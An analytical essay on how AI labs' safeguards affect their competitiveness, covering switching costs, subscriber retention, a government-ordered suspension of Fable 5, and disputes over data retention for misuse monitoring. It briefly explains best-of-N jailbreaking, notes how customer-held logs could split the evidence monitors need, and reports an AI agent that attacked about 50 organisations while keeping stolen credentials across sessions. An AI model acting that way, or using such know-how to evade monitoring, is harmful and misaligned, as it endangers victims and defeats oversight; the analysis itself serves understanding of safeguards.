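Safeguards that delay a release reduce a lab's lead over its rivals. At the usual pace of progress, rivals gained about 2.3 points in the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so a lab with a lead smaller than that would have been behind by the time it launched.

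Safeguards that weaken a model's answers also reduce its lead over competitors. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 was 23.6 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1 removed 5.1 of those points, about a fifth of the lead. For a cybersecurity team that needed the blocked tasks, the safeguards might have removed the entire lead.

The table probably overstates the value of a lead. OpenRouter's customers care more about capability than most buyers do, and some of those who leave a model move to the same lab's next version, so the lab doesn't lose them. For translation, where an overtaken model keeps its customers, the same method would give a lead no value. Fable 5 also fits this calculation poorly. It was ahead of Sol in July, but it sold about as well as a model only as good as Sol would have at twice Sol's price. Among Ramp's customers,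 its lead was apparently worth close to nothing after subtracting the effects of its safeguards and other burdens.

Leads are also short. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain usually takes more than four months. But on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 went on sale, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

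A lab can't sensibly tighten and loosen its safeguards every time the ranking changes. It has to choose safeguards that customers will accept even when a rival's model is just as good. On this calculation, that leaves almost no room for a burden that the rival doesn't also impose. More closed labs are becoming serious competitors. Kharazian reported that 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

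Safety overhead is easier to sustain when all the closed labs share it, because it then depends on their lead over open-weight models, which has been steadier than any one closed lab's lead over the others.

### How close are the open-weight models?

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. At Epoch's rate of progress, those gaps correspond to about 3.5 and 7 points, though Raschka used a different index. The gap varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where closed labs' safeguards are among the strictest.

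According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. A buyer that can easily tell when a task has failed could try Ergo first and send the failures to Opus. For 100 equally expensive tasks, the Ergo attempts would cost as much as 10 Opus tasks and the retries as much as 35, for a total of 45 instead of 100. The saving looks much less attractive if a failure might go unnoticed until a customer complains.

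Few businesses have moved to open-weight models so far. In September, Ramp found that 6.4 percent of businesses that buy AI, or 3.6 percent of all businesses on its platform, paid for a service that offers open-weight models. Many of these services also sell closed models, so Ramp thinks the true figure is lower. But the figure could also miss firms that run an open model on their own machines or rent one from their usual cloud company.

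That is far below the 69 percent of tokens that open-weight models had reached on OpenRouter. The two figures can differ this much because a few heavy users can account for most of a marketplace's tokens while being a tiny share of businesses. Ramp Economics Lab found that first-time buyers still chose American closed labs, but advanced spenders were putting more money into open models. Since the heaviest spenders provide most of the labs' business revenue, the labs could lose a lot of sales with little change in the adoption rate.

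That hadn't happened by September. Ramp concluded that open and Chinese models weren't driving the shift to cheaper AI, and that businesses were mostly choosing standard models from the same closed labs. For those buyers, a good-enough model usually meant Terra or Sonnet. The labs earned less from them but kept them as customers and could still screen their requests.

A lead in quality can't fully explain why most businesses have kept paying for closed models. By the calculation above, even a six-month lead would justify a price only 2.3 to 4.3 times as high, but closed models have cost about ten times as much as open ones with similar scores.

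## What holds customers in place, and what lets them leave?

Some businesses keep paying a closed lab because leaving would cost more than it saves. For the bank in the earlier example, switching might cost from $10,000 to $200,000, depending on how much of the original purchase it would have to repeat.

### The steps of an enterprise purchase

A bank that wants a model to answer client emails usually goes through something like these six steps. The last three columns show how much of each step the bank repeats after a switch.

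| Step | What the bank does | New model, same lab | New lab, same cloud company | New lab, direct contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security review | Checks how the supplier protects data and who can reach it | Little | Some | All |
| Data-processing terms | Agrees where the supplier keeps prompts, for how long and why | Only if the new model has different rules | Some | All |
| Spending commitment | Promises a minimum spend, often for a discount | None | None, if the promise was to the cloud company | A new contract, while the old one still runs |
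| Approval of a named model | Allows one model for one purpose | All | All | All |
| Integration | Connects its software to the model | Little | Some | Some |
| Testing | Tries prompts and agents on real work | All | All | All |

The bank has to approve and test any new model, even one from the same lab. Most of the legal and security work depends on who sells the model, so a cloud company that offers several labs' models makes it much easier to change labs. Microsoft's Azure began selling Anthropic's models only after Demirer and colleagues had finished collecting their data in 2025. A firm that had approved only Microsoft can now move from OpenAI to Anthropic without adding a new supplier.

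Testing is expensive even for a simple task. Suppose the current model gets 2 percent of emails wrong, and the bank wants to notice if a replacement gets 3 percent wrong. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference, the number of emails to check from each model is

n = 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800.

Checking both sets would cost about $15,000 if an employee who costs $40 an hour spent three minutes on each email. That alone is more than the lower estimate for the whole switch, although software can do some of the checking.

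Agents need more testing because their errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it does so only 67 percent of the time. A small difference between two models can therefore rule one of them out for longer tasks, even if it hardly matters for single emails.

But firms that keep up with new models pay for much of this testing anyway. A bank that adopted each of Anthropic's three Fable models would have run its tests three times. Adding a rival's model to a test already under way adds only the cost of the extra checking, about $7,600 in this example. Frequent releases therefore give customers regular chances to compare suppliers at little extra cost.

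Prompts and tools written for one model may also work less well with another. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Sonnet was still used more on OpenRouter, where switching models takes little work. *Demand for LLMs* suggests that Sonnet may have worked better with particular coding tools, had a stronger brand, or been better in ways the benchmark missed. Of these, only the fit with coding tools is a switching cost. If customers used Sonnet because it was better, they would have left once a better model came along.

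### How many firms already use several models

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's business customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of the firms with several models still put over 90 percent of their usage on one of them, so at least three-quarters of all the firms relied almost entirely on a single model. Many of the others gave a second model at least 15 percent of their usage.

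Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting rather than dividing their work between models suited to different tasks. The data also provide little evidence of how ready firms were to leave a lab, since a firm's second model on Azure was usually another OpenAI model.

More recent figures from OpenRouter show even less use of multiple models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8 percent of the marketplace's applications used two or more models in the latest month, so the median application sent all its tokens to one model. These customers can change models by editing a setting, so the work of integration explains little of their reliance on a single model. Some may also use models outside OpenRouter, which the data wouldn't show.

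By contrast, *Demand for LLMs* found that four popular applications, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, all used a mix of models. But thousands of people use these tools, and each can choose a model, so an application can use ten models even if every user is loyal to one.

A second supplier can make it much easier for a firm to switch, even if it handles only 5 percent of the firm's work. To give it that work, the firm must already have completed the security review, signed the contract and connected its software, so it can move most of the other 95 percent after testing alone. A firm that has only tried a second model from the same lab cannot switch labs this easily, but the Azure data count both firms as multihoming.

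Surveys of managers blur this difference too, since someone with a test account can truthfully report using several suppliers. Some of the best-known surveys come from investors with a stake in the answer. Demirer and colleagues list Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, among the earlier sources on business demand. Academic surveys can have industry ties too. Farronato, Asoni and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, disclose that one of them joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council after the research and that others had advised Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI. Such ties don't make the answers wrong, but records of what firms used are better evidence.

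### What routers and gateways change

A router, or gateway, is a service that directs each request from a firm's software to one of several suppliers. The firm connects its software to the router once and can then set rules, such as sending short questions to a cheap model or trying a second supplier when the first is down. OpenRouter lets developers name fallback models in advance.

This removes most of the integration work but changes little else in the table. The bank still has to test each model and read each supplier's data terms. It also has to review the router, another company that handles its prompts.

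According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter charged customers who used their own lab accounts 5 percent of the normal cost of each request. At that rate, the bank with a bill of $2,400 a day would pay OpenRouter $120 a day. Moving to a lab without a 10 percent overhead would save the bank $240 a day, so keeping the option to switch would cost half of what switching saves. A large firm can avoid the fee by running gateway software on its own machines.

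Even on OpenRouter, some labs keep customers better than others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that 12.8 percent of Anthropic's new accounts were still active in their twelfth week, compared with 6.4 percent of Meta's. DeepSeek kept the most accounts for the first five weeks and Anthropic from the sixth. Most of the customers who left, and many of those who disappeared when the GPT-5.6 discount ended, were probably only trying a model and had built nothing that would keep them using it.

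### Consumers leave more easily

People who pay for a chatbot themselves face none of these procedures. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied American credit and debit card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from January 2021 to April 2026. The full data cover 174 million consumers, but the baseline sample has 82 million because it includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). A person with fewer might be using another card that the data don't include.

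About 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services in April 2026. Annual retention, the share of new subscribers still paying a year later, ranged from 20 to 45 percent across the four companies. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives more detail on the two largest labs:

| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
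| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

Most of the losses come early. Anthropic loses about 35 percent of new subscribers in the first month, but only about 5 percent a month between months six and twelve. OpenAI loses 23 percent in the first month and about 3 percent a month in the later period. Someone who has subscribed for six months is therefore much less likely to leave than the annual figure suggests.

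Some apparent cancellations may not be real. For example, a subscriber who switches to paying through Apple's app store could disappear from the card data. But Netflix and Spotify kept about 70 percent of their subscribers for a year in the same data, so the gap between AI and other subscriptions is probably real.

PNC Bank's data seem to show the opposite. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that the bank saw little churn and found subscriptions "getting stickier". The two findings may describe different people. Egan and colleagues can measure annual retention only for people who first paid by April 2025. PNC found that the share of households paying for AI had grown by 155 percent in a year, so many of its subscribers must be recent, and they may be staying longer than earlier ones did.

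Subscribers also seem far more sensitive to price than firms that buy tokens. Faisal reports that a 10 percent price rise would cut demand by 46 percent, an elasticity of 4.6. If that elasticity stayed constant throughout the increase, demand would fall by 35 percent, still about four times the drop implied by the estimates for OpenRouter's customers. Egan and colleagues got the elasticity from a model of how consumers choose, so it depends more on assumptions than the retention rates do.

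A small survey found a weaker response. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Of the 69 who answered, 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor, 14.5 percent said they would stop using AI tools, and 22 percent said they would move to a cheaper plan. OpenAI would lose the first two groups, about 35 percent of respondents, compared with 64 percent at a constant elasticity of 4.6. Claude subscribers answered similarly, but there were only 18 of them.

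The higher elasticity would leave a lab very little room for costly screening on subscriptions. A company that maximises current profit at an elasticity of 4.6 has a gross margin of about 22 percent, with computing costs making up the other 78 percent of the price. The 2025 classifiers added 24 percent to computing costs, and absorbing that increase would remove 86 percent of the company's gross profit. The 2026 version added 0.8 percent, which would remove about 3 percent of gross profit.

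OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic. Egan and colleagues put consumer subscriptions at about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20 percent of Anthropic's.

Consumers also show little attachment to a particular company. Egan and colleagues found that people differ greatly in how much they value AI, but those who value OpenAI's products highly tend to value Anthropic's highly too. Paying for several services was common but became less so as each service became more capable. Gunther, in *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens*, found that only 6 percent of OpenAI's customers also used Anthropic, but OpenAI had almost five times as many paying consumers in the card data. If the two sources are comparable, these shared customers would make up about 29 percent of Anthropic's customers, and they could drop Claude without signing up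 for anything new.

Some people switch companies when a new model comes out. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to that company or resubscribed rose by about 25 percent that month and 23 percent the next, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Harvard study. These increases are relative, so if 2 percent of users normally switched or resubscribed in a month, 2.5 percent would do so in the month of a release. A safety review that delays a model by a month would postpone that gain, but most subscribers would stay where they were either way.

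The consumer findings don't carry over directly to businesses. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts the consumer figures with a survey of business software companies, which kept a median of 91 percent of their existing customers' revenue in 2025. The survey measures revenue, whereas the card data count people, so a company could lose many small customers and still keep 91 percent of its revenue. Business software is also usually sold on annual contracts, while many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice.

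### The 19 days without Fable 5

In June 2026 every Fable 5 customer had to find something else to use. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

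The evidence on what customers used in the meantime is indirect. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement because it was already answering the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged. A bank could move to it without a new supplier or contract. Opus 4.8 also took the largest share of spending on Claude among Ramp's customers in July. That is consistent with customers switching from Fable to Opus, but Opus was popular for other reasons, including its price. The security leaders who protested against the order named GLM-5.2 as a replacement, but didn't show how many customers had adopted it.

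Some customers evidently returned to Fable or tried it for the first time, because it accounted for 8 percent of Ramp's July spending. Nobody can work out a return rate from that, because there is no normal month to compare with July. Fable launched in June and disappeared the same month, after less than two weeks on sale.

Customers who returned faced the stricter safeguards, which 9to5Google expected to cause more fallbacks. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

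The withdrawal is a poor test of lock-in. Few large firms can review, approve and integrate a model in under two weeks, so most customers had little invested in Fable and could leave it easily. A better test would compare spending on Anthropic through the summer between firms that used Fable heavily before 12 June and similar firms that hadn't started using it. Ramp's records would allow this comparison.

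The episode did show customers that a model can become unavailable in an evening. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the government a "fragile truce". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check AI users' nationality.

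Moving to OpenAI would only partly protect a firm from another such order, because the US government could restrict an OpenAI model in the same way. In June, an approved backup model from the same lab would have been enough. A firm worried about orders that cover every American lab would want to run an open-weight model on its own machines, because no supplier could switch it off.

### How much room switching costs give a lab

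A customer will put up with a burden as long as avoiding it would cost more. If switching costs K and the customer expects to spend B on the model over its planning period, an otherwise identical rival becomes attractive once the burden exceeds a fraction K/B of the price. Fable versions lasted about 12 weeks before Anthropic replaced them, so the table shows this limit for a bank that plans 12 weeks ahead and for one that plans a year ahead. The last column is for a customer that spends $10 million a year.

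| Switching cost | Bank, 12 weeks | Bank, one year | $10 million customer, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 99% | 23% | 2% |

If switching costs $200,000, the bank might tolerate almost any safeguard until the next model comes out. The $10 million customer has much less reason to tolerate one, because $200,000 is a small part of its bill. But large customers often have more to move. If this one had 50 applications that each cost $50,000 to rewrite and test, switching would cost $2.5 million and the limit would be 25 percent. A company that spends the same amount on one coding tool could leave over a far smaller burden.

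These limits apply only to work a firm has already built around a model. A new project has no prompts to rewrite, so the firm can choose the supplier with the lightest safeguards. Because the market is growing so fast, much of next year's revenue will come from new projects.

This may be why observers disagree so sharply about lock-in. *Competition in GenAI* (2024), from the think tank cep, warned that switching costs, together with high fixed costs and control of several stages of the supply chain, threatened competition. CCIA (2026), an industry association representing large technology companies, points to falling prices and market leaders that "keep getting overtaken". CCIA has an interest in persuading regulators that competition is healthy, but the usage data support its claim about market leaders. A lab can keep its existing customers and still lose its lead if most new work goes to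 a rival.

A lab can also lower the burden customers will accept if it prompts them to prepare to leave. Suppose a new restriction leads the bank to review a second lab, sign a contract and test its model, which lowers the cost of a later switch from $200,000 to $10,000. Over a one-year horizon, the burden the bank will accept drops from 23 percent to 1.1 percent. If the lab then withdraws the restriction, the bank still has its second supplier. The preparation becomes outdated as new models come out, but keeping it current costs much less than starting again.

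Burdens that annoy a customer equally can therefore have very different effects later. A 1 percent price rise is unlikely to make a bank's lawyers look for another lab, but a new data rule would go directly to them for review. Such rules led some firms to restrict use of Fable, though that alone doesn't show they made lasting plans to leave.

Fable's fallbacks may also have inadvertently made it easier for customers to leave. A software firm that has written code to pass refused requests to another Claude model needs to make only modest changes to send them to a rival's model instead.

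## What happened when Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data?

From 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, any business that used them had to let its supplier keep the prompts and answers for 30 days. This was one of Anthropic's least popular safeguards, although it did not raise customers' bills or block any requests. For most customers the rule was nothing new. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that consumer plans and the company's chat service for businesses already kept data. The rule made a difference only to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), many of them regulated firms.

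To use Fable 5, those organisations had to turn retention on, usually for a single workspace (a separate part of a customer's account). On Microsoft Azure, they had to open a separate subscription. At first, no customer could use Fable 5 with ZDR, whatever their contract terms.

When customers bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's own model services, the cloud company kept the retained text. The copies were still outside the customer's own account, under rules the customer hadn't written, though a bank that already trusts Amazon to store its records might mind this less.

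Even Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms let it store text to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

### What a single request can't reveal

Anthropic's main example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If the classifier misses one variation in 500, an attacker who tries 500 has a 63 percent chance of success (1 − (499/500)^500 ≈ 0.63).

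A lab could probably notice this attack without keeping any text, because the stored classifier results would show hundreds of blocked requests from one account. The text matters more when no single request looks bad enough to block. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

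Stolen credentials are even harder to detect, because a thief with a bank's API key can send requests that look like the bank's own until someone compares them with the bank's usual traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave stolen credentials as one reason for storing data, and AI agents that take destructive actions on their own as another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, handing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next.

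These examples justify keeping text for some time, but not specifically for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had never argued for that number. A longer period catches slower attacks but leaves more text on file. If an attacker spreads the work evenly over 90 days, a 30-day store never holds more than a third of it.

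By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the retained text. If an automated system flagged something, one of a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted unflagged text after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

In an August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

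### Why customers objected

A regulated firm can agree with all of this and still be unable to use the model. According to Anthropic, a firm that lets a new company hold its data has to notify its customers, change their contracts, and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. Some rules also restrict who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal files or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the firm's own staff have.

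Others didn't trust the labs. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the cybersecurity adviser Optiv, said the risk of any business data ending up in a model's training was "unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, but customers had to trust it to keep that promise.

ZDR wouldn't completely remove that suspicion either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI collect metadata (information about how customers use a service), and that some customers found the labs unclear about what the metadata contains.

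Some of the loudest critics sell businesses other ways to use AI. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that firms give up knowledge as well as money when they use AI. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. 李 reported in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户* that Microsoft was trying to win over OpenAI's business customers and had offered at least one of them a system that runs entirely on private servers.

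### How far the restrictions went

Forlini quoted a consultant who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry had "totally rejected it". The consultant spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. The firms that have been named reacted more mildly. Most of what is public about them comes from one September report by the technology news site The Information, which 李 summarised in detail, and the summary names no firm that stopped buying from Anthropic altogether.

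Palantir came closest to switching. Its platform gives customers access to several labs' models, and the company had already been pressing Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention (ZDR) for every model. After the June rule, Palantir stopped offering Fable on the platform. By mid-September it had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under ZDR. This is the clearest case of the rule helping a rival, because Palantir's customers could get a competing frontier model on a platform that no longer offered Fable.

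The other firms kept Fable, or Claude in general, away from their most sensitive work:

- Nvidia, the chip maker, used Fable only for less sensitive tasks such as work on open-source software. For core operations such as monitoring its supply chain, it used its own Nemotron models.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government, banned Fable from work involving its proprietary cybersecurity software.
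- A large American utility gave up plans to test Fable on core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused to grant irrevocable ZDR. It went on using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.
- The drug company Novo Nordisk let staff use Claude with public and general material but not with proprietary data.

The rule may not have caused all of this. Novo Nordisk's limit covers every Claude model, including those that still offered ZDR, so it looks like a general policy. Nvidia has good reason to use Nemotron, its own model, whatever Anthropic does. The utility's decision is the best evidence that the rule had an effect, because it dropped a specific project over a specific term.

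Anthropic mostly lost tasks rather than whole customers. These tasks included work on cybersecurity software and the power grid, where an attacker who hijacked an account could do great damage. If Booz Allen's engineers moved that work to an older Claude model with zero data retention, the model was less dangerous, but nobody compared their requests over time.

Palantir and the utility both wanted a promise that would bind Anthropic in future. Customers had learned from the June rule that having ZDR on the current model was little assurance of having it on the next. A firm that spends a year building on Claude needs to know that the next model's terms will be acceptable, but a lab that expects its models to become more dangerous can hardly guarantee that.

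Some customers supported the monitoring itself. Anthropic said the companies it consulted generally understood why it wanted to keep data, and it published praise from Wells Fargo, Stripe, Snowflake and others. But Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and all of them were about the system that replaced its storage in September. The statements are evidence that large customers accept monitoring, but they don't show that those customers accepted the original rule.

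### OpenAI keeps zero retention

OpenAI responded on 19 August, ten weeks after the rule took effect, with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which said that eligible API customers could keep zero data retention on its strongest models. OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

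OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. It said that its existing safeguards for ZDR customers checked each interaction separately, but that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Until a customer got the new system, OpenAI was therefore selling that customer a frontier model without the monitoring that both labs considered necessary.

Under Private Safety Processing, a ZDR customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated software analyses it. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the text to appeal. The one exception, which already applied to ZDR, is that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US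 law requires it to report them.

OpenAI was also developing a version in which it retains the encrypted text itself, without human access, and the customer controls the keys.

OpenAI's promise of ZDR was less firm than the headline suggested. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. It would then store those customers' text in encrypted form and keep people from reviewing it unless the law requires otherwise. Under a second provision, called Safety Retention, it can keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. IntuitionLabs described both rights before the product was finished, when OpenAI still called the first one "Eyes Off".

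The two labs' policies were therefore more similar than they looked. OpenAI also keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for ZDR. But the difference was still large for a buyer choosing a model in August, because Anthropic had withdrawn ZDR from everyone who used its strongest models, while OpenAI still offered it and reserved the power to withdraw it from some customers.

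### Anthropic moves the data to the customer

On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) together with Fable 5.1. Monitoring continues under EFS, but customers can keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as backing away from the requirement after businesses pushed back.

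The dates only partly support the idea that OpenAI forced the change. Anthropic had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a financial-security group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on it, so Anthropic must have started well before 19 August. The temporary return of ZDR needed no such preparation. I think competition is a likelier explanation for that return, because Anthropic could have made customers wait for EFS but instead gave up the monitoring for a while.

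The table compares the June rule with what each lab now offers to customers who won't let it store their text.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own services | The customer | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The supplier by default; eligible customers could add their own | The customer | The customer |
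| Who runs the monitoring | Automated systems, mostly Anthropic's | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| What the lab learns from a flag | Approved staff can read the text | The type and severity of the activity | What the customer reports back |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |

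EFS alerts are called Safety Cases. According to Pogorelec, they contain no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team can collect them from storage or through an API. Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

The two systems differ most in what happens after a flag. OpenAI gets a signal and can suspend an account because of it, but can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false, so an innocent customer may have to hand over text to get its access back. Under EFS, the customer decides what happened, which protects it from the lab's mistakes but relies on the customer's honesty and competence. An employee who is misusing the model might be on the team that receives the alert.

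Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic originally wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

### What still depends on trust

Even if the customer holds the keys, the lab's software has to decrypt a conversation to look for an attack in it, so the customer must trust that the software passes on only the alert. Technical measures can reduce how much trust is needed. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists confidential computing, which runs software in a sealed part of a processor, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there. The talk also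 lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals and how to respond to incidents.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details weren't public at the time of the preview. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one. Customers' engineers can examine it, but a description of the design doesn't prove that the system follows it.

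Having each customer hold its own data may also weaken the monitoring. Suppose an attacker steals keys from ten companies and sends a tenth of the requests through each. A lab that holds all the text can connect the requests, but if each company holds its own, each store contains only a tenth of the pattern, which may not be enough to trigger an alert. The lab could still compare alerts across companies, but only if some were triggered. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems, which divides the evidence further. Neither lab has published detection rates for the old and new arrangements, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

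### What custody costs the customer

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. This is a trivial sum for the bank that answers 120,000 emails a day, which pays about $72,000 a month for the model. At 1,300 tokens per email and about four bytes per token, 30 days of emails take up about 19 gigabytes. Storing them would cost less than a dollar a month at two cents per gigabyte, and writing each one to storage separately might add $18.

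Reviewing the alerts would cost more. If the monitoring wrongly flagged one email in 100,000 (an invented rate), the bank would get 36 false alarms a month. If a security analyst who costs $80 an hour spent half an hour on each, the reviews would cost $1,440 a month, or 2 percent of the model bill.

For this bank, EFS would replace a burden that no discount could offset with one as burdensome as a 2 percent price rise, without Anthropic dropping the monitoring. Smaller firms gain less because setting up storage, keys and access rules takes roughly the same work whether a firm spends $72,000 a month or $700, and a firm without a security team has nobody to read the alerts.

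### The position in December 2026

Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models, on every platform that sells them. As in June, a business that had ZDR and doesn't qualify for an exception can either accept retention or use an older or weaker Claude model.

Eligible customers can use all three Fable models under ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic calls this a transition to EFS and says it may change or withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse. Software companies that build products on Claude can extend the arrangement to their own customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

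EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic had aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn, so it is a little behind schedule. Pogorelec reported that customers could use it directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Businesses have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.

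OpenAI's documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Neither company has published how many customers use its system.

Large regulated buyers got Anthropic to give up holding their data, but not to end monitoring across sessions. Both labs built that monitoring into their new systems, and The Stack noted that EFS still requires customers to store data for Anthropic's software to check. Screening of individual requests also continued throughout. Both labs can still change the terms, so these buyers didn't get the irrevocable guarantee that Palantir and the utility had asked for.

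I think this was a better outcome for safety than Anthropic had reason to fear. Most of the objections were about who stored the text and who read it, which engineers could do something about. If customers had objected to monitoring itself, Anthropic would have had to choose between the safeguard and the sales.

### The safety lost in the meantime

Because of the temporary ZDR, Anthropic can't compare a customer's conversations over time from early September until that customer moves to EFS. This gap in monitoring lasted at least until the beta opened almost 12 weeks later, and it continues for customers who haven't moved yet. Anthropic released two stronger versions of Fable during those weeks.

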